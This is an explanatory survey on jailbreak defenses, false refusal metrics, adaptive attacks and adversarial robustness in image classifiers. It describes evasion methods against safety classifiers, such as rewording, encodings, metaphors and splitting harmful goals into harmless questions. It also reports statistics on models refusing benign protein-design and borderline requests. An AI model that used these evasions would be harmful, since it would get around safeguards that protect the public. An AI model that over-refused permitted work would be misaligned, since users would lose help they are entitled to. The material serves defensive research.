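# Whether jailbreak defenses with few false refusals survive adaptive attacks

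## Jailbreak defenses, false refusals and adaptive attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help it should refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. But persuasive rewording, translation into rarely used languages and strings of characters found by computer search have all drawn harmful answers from models that refuse the same request when it is worded plainly.

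Researchers and companies have developed many jailbreak defenses, and papers introducing them tend to report that the defense stops nearly every attack in a test set and refuses almost no harmless requests. The first result often comes from tests using attacks that existed before the defense did. An attacker who studies the defense may do much better, and a developer who then tightens it may cause it to refuse more harmless requests. It is still unclear whether a defense can achieve both results against such an attacker, partly because researchers use the same names for different measurements.

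Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can seriously limit a model's usefulness. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest* that a model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless but also useless. In automated scientific work, a program that chains several steps of protein design through a language model stops altogether when the model refuses one of them.

### Where a defense can sit

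The easiest defense to add is a warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The developer can also train the model further on examples of attacks paired with refusals, in the hope that it will also refuse attacks unlike the examples.

The remaining places for a defense are outside the model's own writing. A detector is a separate classifier, or a probe on the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), that blocks inputs or outputs. Some input detectors are simple. A perplexity filter, for example, catches machine-made gibberish by measuring how improbable the text is. Other detectors are themselves language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One classifier reads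 the user's input. Another scores the reply at every token as the model produces it, and the system cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. The Anthropic team did not expect either classifier to stop every attack alone and relied on the layers together.

However, inputs and outputs are hard to judge separately. In later tests, attackers got the guarded model to answer in substitutions and metaphors that look innocent to anyone who has not read the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the input that prompted it.

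Unlike the other defenses, such as a warning in a system prompt, a detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is either the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt does. The two rates can differ greatly for the same defense. In a hypothetical case where each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts at one goal succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

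Studies also differ in what they count as harmful output. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two toxicity classifiers flagged the model's reply. This is a loose standard, since a reply can be offensive but of no practical use. Sharma and colleagues graded replies against lists of the technical details that a model without safeguards would supply, and checked whether an attack recovered at least half of that detail. They were most concerned with universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that a novice attempting something dangerous needs many correct answers in a row, so a trick that extracts only one gives little help.

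Papers on detectors often report a detection rate instead of an attack success rate. Subtracting the detection rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate, because the model may still refuse to answer an attack prompt that the detector misses. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) warn against this subtraction for their own results in *Beyond AUROC*, because they measured the detection of attack prompts and make no claim about the prevention of harmful outputs.

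### Counting false refusals

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests in a named set that a system refuses. Researchers use three kinds of set, and the same system can have a very low rate on one and a very high rate on another.

The first kind consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, written by hand in ten types, including words with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violent words in a safe setting such as a video game. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model cannot score well by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, separating full refusals from partial ones, in which the model both declines and answers. With its original system prompt, Meta's open model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that system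 prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 16 safe prompts (6.4%), 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters.

XSTest soon became too easy, with Llama 3 answering nearly all of its prompts, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench*. They automated the writing of harder prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into several harmless ones, and three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. A subset of about 1,000, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains prompts that were voted safe but that at least three leading models had refused.

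That selection rule affects the scores. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues consider the full set the better guide to normal use. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful. Choosing prompts because models refused them probably concentrates those mislabeled prompts in the hard subset. Both benchmarks are still used. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 hand-filtered prompts from OR-Bench.

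Borderline sets can also focus on one profession. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign trials, GPT-5.5 57.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 3.8%. All three refused at least 96% of trials on a separate control set of plainly harmful requests, so Gemini's low figure does not come from a general failure to refuse. Weidener and colleagues tested the models through their providers' commercial interfaces, so the percentages describe each provider's whole service, including any filters around the model.

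The second kind of set is ordinary chat logs. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by giving people free use of ChatGPT models in exchange for consent to publish the conversations, and collected about a million of them. Most are mundane, and in a sample of the English conversations, about 62% asked for help with writing. But at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns, and well-known jailbreak prompts copied from the internet appear thousands of times. Some of the blocks when a filter is run on WildChat are therefore correct. Researchers who want a benign sample have to clean the data first, and their methods differ. The name WildChat also covers more than one version of the dataset, which has grown to 4.8 million conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) keeps only those from before September 2024, because the later logs show huge spikes of traffic that does not look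 like conversation.

The third kind is production traffic, the requests that a company's users send. No one has labeled all of these requests as harmful or harmless, so companies report a flag rate, the share of all traffic that a classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly.

### Why a flag rate is not a false refusal rate

Let *h* be the harmful share of traffic, *d* the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and *f* its false refusal rate. Then

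flag rate = *h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*.

Take a million requests, again with invented numbers, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier blocks 900 of the harmful ones and 500 of the rest. Its flag rate is 0.14% and its false refusal rate 0.05%, and nearly two thirds of its blocks are correct. Since the first term cannot be negative, *f* is at most the flag rate divided by (1 − *h*). When harmful requests are rare, then, a low flag rate does guarantee a low false refusal rate on that same traffic, averaged over all harmless requests. (It leaves out refusals by the guarded model itself, which come on top.)

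A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for some users. Suppose that one harmless request in a thousand is borderline, such as a biologist's question about a toxin, and that a filter blocks 60% of these and 0.04% of the rest. It then blocks 0.1% of all harmless traffic. On a benchmark made up entirely of borderline questions, the same filter at the same threshold refuses 60%. Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder form of this in one of their detectors, a probe that flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

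Developers sometimes choose this pattern deliberately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets the threshold of Google's detectors by minimizing a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless prompt that closely resembles an attack 2. A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A benchmark of borderline prompts counts all of these refusals as errors.

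The same arithmetic causes trouble when a researcher sets a threshold on one collection of prompts and uses it on another. Tehabsim and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A researcher chooses a budget α, say 5%, runs the detector on a calibration set *C* of benign prompts, and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, so that 5% of *C* lies above it. The budget is then guaranteed only on *C*. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation with those of stored benign and malicious examples, on curated instructions from the Dolly dataset. With a 5% budget, MTK flagged 11.6% of benign prompts from real users for one underlying model and 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2% for three others.

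The share of chats flagged also varies between collections of real users' chats. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flag 1% of a cleaned WildChat sample flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of a similarly cleaned sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of chats. A public sample can also overstate the rate on a developer's own traffic. At Anthropic, thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat flagged less than 0.1% of the company's traffic. A claim of "under 1% false refusals" therefore means little unless readers know which prompts were used to represent harmless use and who chose them.

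### Static and adaptive attackers

Attack success depends on the attacker, much as false refusals depend on the test set. A static attack is either fixed in advance or generic, run without regard to the defense. For example, a tester may replay published jailbreaks or run a standard search algorithm with its usual settings. An adaptive attack is one that an attacker designs or optimizes against the particular defense under test.

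*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker generates candidate inputs, scores them by how the defended system responds, and uses the best to produce the next batch. A program can run the loop by following gradients (calculations of how each small change in the input would shift the model's output), by training a second language model to write attacks and rewarding it for progress, or by generating variations on earlier attempts. People can also run the loop, and in the team's experience they often beat the programs. The team used such loops to get past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

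An attack's success depends partly on how much the attacker can observe. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see either the model's probabilities for each token or, in the most restricted case, just the finished text. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only the finished text, while anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. If an attacker who sees only the finished text can break a defense, better-informed attackers can too. But an attack that uses white-box access may not work without it, so a white-box success against a laboratory model is weaker evidence that a guarded commercial service can be broken.

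Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker ample computing power, following the custom in computer security of testing a mechanism assuming that the attacker knows how it works. Even so, any measured attack success rate is a lower bound, because a more skilled or more patient team may find a better attack. This kind of testing, in which people or programs try to break a system for its developer or an evaluator, is called red-teaming.

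### The trade-off frontier

One can plot each defense as a point, with its false refusal rate on one axis and its attack success rate on the other. A defense is Pareto-better than another, or dominates it, if it improves one rate without worsening the other. The trade-off frontier is the lowest attack success rate achievable at each false refusal rate. One end is known in advance, because a system that refuses everything has zero attack success and 100% false refusals.

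The frontier is the lowest attack success rate among defenses whose false refusals stay below a given level, and it depends on the attacker. Against a static attack, each defense is scored by that attack's success rate. Against an adaptive attacker, each defense is scored by the highest success rate of any attack available to that attacker. If the static attack is among those available, no defense can have a lower score against the adaptive attacker than against the static attack, so the adaptive frontier is never below the static one, though how far above it lies has to be measured.

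Cui and colleagues' results suggest a tradeoff. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the harmful prompts were plain requests without any adaptive attack, and a correlation among released models does not show what a better-designed model could achieve. Some models are clearly far from the best achievable tradeoff. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of benign protein-design tasks rose from 32.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, while both models refused 100% of the most dangerous versions. The extra refusals brought no gain on those prompts, though they might have increased resistance to jailbreaks, which RefusalBench does not test.

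The choice of attacker can reverse an evaluation's conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a fixed set of attacks, 80% succeed against an undefended model, which also refuses 2% of harmless requests. Two filters are available.

| (invented numbers) | False refusals | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2% | 80% | not measured |
| Filter A | 3% | 2% | 90% |
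| Filter B | 15% | 10% | 40% |

Under static attack, Filter A dominates Filter B because it lets through fewer attacks and refuses fewer harmless requests. When an attacker adapts to each filter in turn, the attack success rate rises to 90% against A and 40% against B. The false refusal rates stay the same because harmless users' behavior and the filters' thresholds have not changed. A still has far fewer false refusals, but B now stops many more attacks, so neither dominates. (A's 90% exceeds the 80% for the undefended model because the two numbers come from different attacks. An attacker who adapted to the undefended model would presumably also get past 80%.)

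Someone who reads only the static column will badly overrate Filter A. But the table doesn't show that the buyer must choose between many false refusals and many successful attacks, because it doesn't rule out a better filter. A third filter, C, with 3% false refusals and 5% adaptive attack success, would dominate the other two.

A single well-documented adaptive attack can show that a given defense was overrated. The claim that no defense can have both low attack success and few false refusals is harder to establish, because it covers every system that anyone could build. A long list of broken defenses makes this broader claim more plausible but doesn't prove it. For a re-test to be relevant to it, researchers have to report false refusals and adaptive attack success for the same system at the same threshold. They also have to define "low" and "few" and specify the prompts and the attacker.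 A formal proof could settle the question for the class of defenses its assumptions cover. A system that kept both rates low through long and skilled red-teaming would be strong evidence against the broader claim, though how strong would depend on the red-teamers' skill.

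## What image classifiers showed about robustness and accuracy

Years before anyone built a jailbreak filter, image recognition researchers studied the tension between resisting attacks and handling ordinary inputs well. An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. An attacker can often change its answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

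Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker alters each picture within a fixed limit. The limit usually caps the change to each pixel, often at 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. A loss of clean accuracy corresponds roughly to false refusals, and low robust accuracy to a high attack success rate. Most of the experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

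### Defenses that fell to attacks made for them

Researchers found it hard to classify altered pictures correctly, so some tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade a detector. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits.

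One detector was a second neural network that read the classifier's internal layers. It caught 99% of the pictures made with two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack that still wasn't aimed at the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the resulting pictures, but it also flagged 28% of ordinary ones. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, the detector failed completely. The alterations had to be about a third larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone, but they were still invisible.

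Another detector worked on MNIST digits only because of their blank edges. Pixels at the edge of these pictures are nearly always exactly zero, and the usual attacks raise them slightly. An attacker who knows this can evade the detector by leaving the edges alone. On CIFAR-10, where the edges are not blank, the detector could not tell altered pictures from ordinary ones.

These attackers had white-box access, but Carlini and Wagner also tested one detector against an attacker who could not see the defended model's parameters. This attacker trained a similar model on separate data and attacked it, and 98% of the resulting pictures also worked against the real system.

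The next defenses seemed to withstand attacks that follow gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defense might round pixel values, so that a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero, or resize the picture at random, so that a gradient computed on one trial misleads the attacker on the next. The standard search then fails to find pictures that fool the classifier, even though they still exist.

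The team replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and averaged gradients over many random draws. These methods broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. The paper that introduced the random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but such an attack reduced its classifier's accuracy to zero.

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defenses included some adaptive attack, which almost none had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and got past all of them. The table gives some results from both re-tests. The limit on the attacker differs between rows, but each re-test kept to the conditions under which robustness had originally been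 claimed.

| Defense | Re-tested by | Robust accuracy reported | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pixel codes plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches and similar changes | Athalye and colleagues | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the picture toward more probable ones | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
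| Models voting by error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Discontinuous activations plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A deliberately diverse group of models | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the input with other pictures, on an adversarially trained model | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, at 5% false positives | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

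The successful attacks were often simple. The paper that proposed the diverse group of models had run several of its attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the group's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points brought it to 7%, and adding a second kind of attack brought it to zero. So testing by a defense's own developers, even with an adaptive attack, is weak evidence that the defense is robust.

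Most of the robustness left in the last column comes from adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. The model in the blending row already had 42.5% robust accuracy without blending. The coarse pixel codes in the first row seem to have reduced robustness, because adversarial training alone does better than that row's 30%.

Across the three re-tests, attackers got past 30 of 32 defenses at least in part. The re-tests are not independent, since Carlini took part in all of them. But the researchers did not report only their successes. Athalye and colleagues covered all of that year's ICLR defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had selected at the outset. The two defenses that held up both used forms of adversarial training, and the original claim for one of them was only 16% accuracy under attack.

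### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated robustness as an optimization problem:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters and *S* the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over pictures. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to each picture that makes the loss largest. The developer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the average loss low even under those changes.

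In practice the developer alternates between altering pictures and updating the model. A program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The developer then updates the model to label the altered picture correctly.

The method depends on the inner search coming close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and it kept ending at about the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The search result comes from particular networks and doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change. Their best models had a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claim, and measured 47% on CIFAR-10.

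Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with these results at a limit of 8/255:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right when clean, wrong when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.20% | 0.00% | 92.20% |
| Half ordinary, half attacked | 84.72% | 37.56% | 47.16% |
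| Attacked | 79.57% | 41.93% | 37.64% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. The ordinary network mislabels one ordinary picture in thirteen. The fully robust version mislabels about one in five, and its robust accuracy is still below 50%.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the data and on how much the attacker may alter each picture. With a limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points and gave 69.92% robust accuracy. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 of the brightness range, clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 97.37%, while robust accuracy rose from zero to 89.92%. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training pictures, especially of digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy because the altered pictures served as additional examples.

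*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the last column of the table the boundary error. This is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) is the sum of the boundary error and the natural error, which is the error on clean pictures. In the table, raising the share of attacked training pictures from half to all adds about 5 points of natural error and removes about 9.5 points of boundary error.

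Their training method, TRADES, penalizes the two errors separately. In simplified form, it minimizes the average of

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* × max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the classifier. The first term penalizes a wrong answer on the clean picture. The second penalizes any change in the answer when the attacker alters the picture, whether or not the first answer was right. The developer chooses *β*. A low value favors clean accuracy and a high value favors robustness, so *β* moves the classifier along a trade-off much as a threshold moves a detector.

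### A task where no classifier has both

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a simple task in which high clean accuracy provably rules out high robust accuracy. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* weak features equals *ηy* plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

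Suppose *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features largely cancels the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will rely on this average.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2*η*, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

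The theorem states that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* (where *δ* now stands for an error rate) has a robust accuracy of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*) against this attacker. To prove it, let *u* be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature matches the label, and *v* its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature does not. These make up shares *p* and 1 − *p* of the data, so

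*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* ≤ *δ*.

After the attack, the weak features look as they would for the opposite label. With probability *p*, the strong feature still matches the true label and so conflicts with the weak ones. The classifier is then right only if it follows the strong feature. It does this at rate *v*, because following the strong feature in a conflict is an error on clean data, and *v* is the rate of that error. With probability 1 − *p*, all the features indicate the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it contradicts them all, which it does at rate *u*. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore *pv* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

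Multiplying the clean-error inequality by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives *pv* + *p*²*u*/(1 − *p*) ≤ *δp*/(1 − *p*). Since *p* is at least one half, *p*²/(1 − *p*) is at least 1 − *p*. The left side is therefore at least the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

With *p* = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19*δ*. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Gaining four more points of clean accuracy therefore means losing at least 76 points of robust accuracy. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

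The theorem rules out only the use of evidence that the attacker can reverse, and the accuracy lost by ignoring that evidence depends on how good the remaining evidence is. In this example, a developer who gives up about five points of clean accuracy gets a classifier that the attacker cannot affect at all. If *p* were 0.999, the loss would be negligible.

### Whether real images force the trade-off

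Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their task so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image sets are different, because pictures of different classes are well separated. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are more than 2*r* apart. If an attacker moves a picture by at most *r*, it stays within *r* of the original and more than *r* from every picture of another class. A classifier that knew all the pictures and chose the class of the nearest one would always be right. The paper therefore concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and that better training could in principle remove it.

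This reply shows that the theorem does not settle the matter for photographs, but the measurements behind it are weaker evidence than they look. They come from finite image sets, and the paper concedes that closer pairs might turn up in an unlimited sample. A finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' own task would also look well separated, because with 10,000 noisy features, two random examples practically never lie within 0.12 (twice the attacker's limit) of each other on every feature. Yet no classifier for that task is both very accurate and robust. Separation guarantees that some classifier is right about the pictures in the sample, but that classifier may have to memorize them. People recognize a truck despite invisible changes to its pixels, which is a better reason for optimism about photographs.

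*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes at least part of the observed loss of accuracy to limited data. It studies robust self-training, in which a model trained in the ordinary way labels additional examples, and a second model trains robustly on both the original and the newly labeled data. The paper proves that this method removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression, and also tests it on CIFAR-10. Because linear regression is much simpler than image recognition, the proof does not show that extra data will remove the trade-off for neural networks.

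Later measurements on trained networks are less encouraging. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) found that the features networks compute from pictures did not separate the classes cleanly for any training method, dataset or network design it tested. It concludes that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is implicit in those features. The pictures themselves may still be separable.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. In a version of the task with one weak feature, an example labeled +1 may happen to have a strong feature of −1. If the attacker moves its weak feature from *η* to −*η*, both features indicate −1, and under the task's own probabilities the example more likely belongs to that class. The paper does not count this as a proper adversarial example, but Tsipras and colleagues do, because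 they keep the original label whatever the attacker changes.

### From images to prompts

Tests of image classifiers can safely assume that a slightly altered photograph keeps its label, because a photograph of a truck still shows a truck after a 3% change in brightness. But rewording a prompt can change what the user is asking for. If an attacker softens a request for a poison recipe into a school chemistry question, a model that answers it has not failed. Researchers therefore have to check again whether each altered prompt, or the reply to it, is harmful.

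Prompts also have no natural limit like 8/255. An attacker can completely rewrite a request, translate it or spread it over several messages. With images, an attacker without a limit could replace the truck with a picture of a frog, and robust accuracy would be meaningless. In a jailbreak, the constraint is on the reply, which has to contain the harmful help. Developers have since applied adversarial training to language models, but they have to choose the set *S* themselves, and the training gives no assurance about attacks outside it.

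Clean accuracy also doesn't correspond exactly to the false refusal rate, because it counts every kind of mistake on ordinary pictures, and a false refusal is only one kind. The nearest image result is in the last row of the first table, where Tramèr and colleagues held the detectors' false positive rate at 5% and still cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. An attack likewise made both filters in the previous section's invented example look worse without changing their false positive rates.

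The lessons about testing apply more directly to jailbreak defenses because they don't depend on pixels. Image classifier defenses got impressive robustness results when the attacks ignored the defense, or when its own developers ran adaptive attacks half-heartedly, but those results did not last. Readers of a jailbreak paper should therefore also ask who attacked the defense and how hard they tried.

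The theorem is useful mainly as an analogy. A filter may rely on word choices that go with harmful intent in ordinary traffic but that an attacker can freely change. Ignoring them would make the filter harder to fool, but the number of false refusals this added would depend on how well the remaining evidence identifies harm. The image results can't be used to estimate that number. The argument from separation is also less reassuring for prompts, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same question, and no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart.

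## Why an adaptive attacker pushes a detector into harmless requests

A poisoner can rewrite a harmful request until a detector scores it like a toxicologist's harmless question, even if the two questions are not identical. To block such rewrites, the defender has to lower the detector's threshold, which also blocks harmless requests with similar scores. This is the usual argument that few false refusals and adaptive robustness conflict.

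Nasr and colleagues applied this reasoning to detectors of prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as an email. Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look harmful out of context, and the team concluded that the detectors could not flag them "without significantly raising the false positive rate on benign data".

### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean score is 0 for harmless requests, 4 for static jailbreaks and 2 for adaptive jailbreaks. If the detector blocks requests that score above 3, it stops 84% of static jailbreaks and refuses only 0.13% of harmless requests, but it stops only 16% of adaptive jailbreaks. To stop 84% of those, the defender has to lower the threshold to 1, which raises false refusals to 16%. Even then, 16% of adaptive attempts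 get through, and an attacker can keep trying.

More generally, let *d* be the gap between the mean scores of attacks and harmless requests, *t* the threshold, and Φ(*z*) the share of a standard normal curve below *z*. Then

false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(*t*), and share of attacks blocked = Φ(*d* − *t*).

| Gap *d* | Attacks blocked at 0.13% false refusals | False refusals needed to block 84% of attacks |
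|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.13% | 84% |

At a given *d*, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a larger *d*. The argument therefore depends on how far the attacker can shrink *d* and whether the defender can do anything besides move the threshold.

### What a lower score costs the attacker

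A rewrite is useful to the attacker only if the model still gives the harmful help. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much help is lost. They made models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. Among the replies that were not refusals, they compared accuracy with that of the original model:

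jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

Attacks in which another language model rewrote the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack that left the question unchanged and put many examples before it reduced accuracy only slightly.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at the maximum, lost 7.7%. Some elaborate encodings got past Anthropic's classifier at least half the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of tests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.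 Variants of that attack with lower classifier scores did not reduce accuracy more than those with higher scores.

These figures probably understate the loss on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on 25 harmful biology prompts and accuracy on the benchmark questions, so they did not directly check the quality of the harmful answers.

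In the worked example, a threshold of 3 lets through 16% of static jailbreaks and 84% of rewritten ones. If the attacker's gain is proportional to the quality of the answer, rewriting helps the attacker as long as it preserves more than about 19% of that quality (16/84). Rewriting would therefore be pointless if it lost 92% of the quality, but a 7.7% loss would hardly matter. For a plan that needs ten correct answers in a row, though, a 7.7% loss on each would cut the chance of getting them all right by about 55%.

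An attacker can also avoid disguise altogether by splitting a harmful goal into questions that are harmless on their own. Fraudsters do something similar when they replace one huge transaction with several smaller ones, an example given in *Adversarial classification* (2018). Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small attacking model put related questions to a larger guarded one and combined the answers. The team measured the leaked information as

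*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀),

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities that the attacking model gave to the correct answer before and after the exchange. With one attacking model, splitting leaked 0.95 on the biology questions, against 0.43 for a standard jailbreak that rewrites the request. The filter flagged it 0.34 times per attack on average, against 1.15 times for the jailbreak. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

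For a defender, these questions are harder to deal with than disguised ones, because harmless users send them too.

### How the defender can widen the gap

The defender can look for evidence that the attacker has not removed. A request may look innocent while the reply contains harmful instructions, which is one reason to check the reply or the whole exchange. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filtering replies is trivial wherever harm is easy to judge.

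Suppose a detector in the worked example also scores the reply, and replies to adaptive jailbreaks average 3 on this second score while harmless replies again average 0. If the two scores vary independently, the best weighted combination has a gap of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The defender can then block 84% of adaptive jailbreaks with 0.46% false refusals instead of 16%. The improvement shrinks if the attacker also disguises the reply, or if the same harmless exchanges tend to score high on both.

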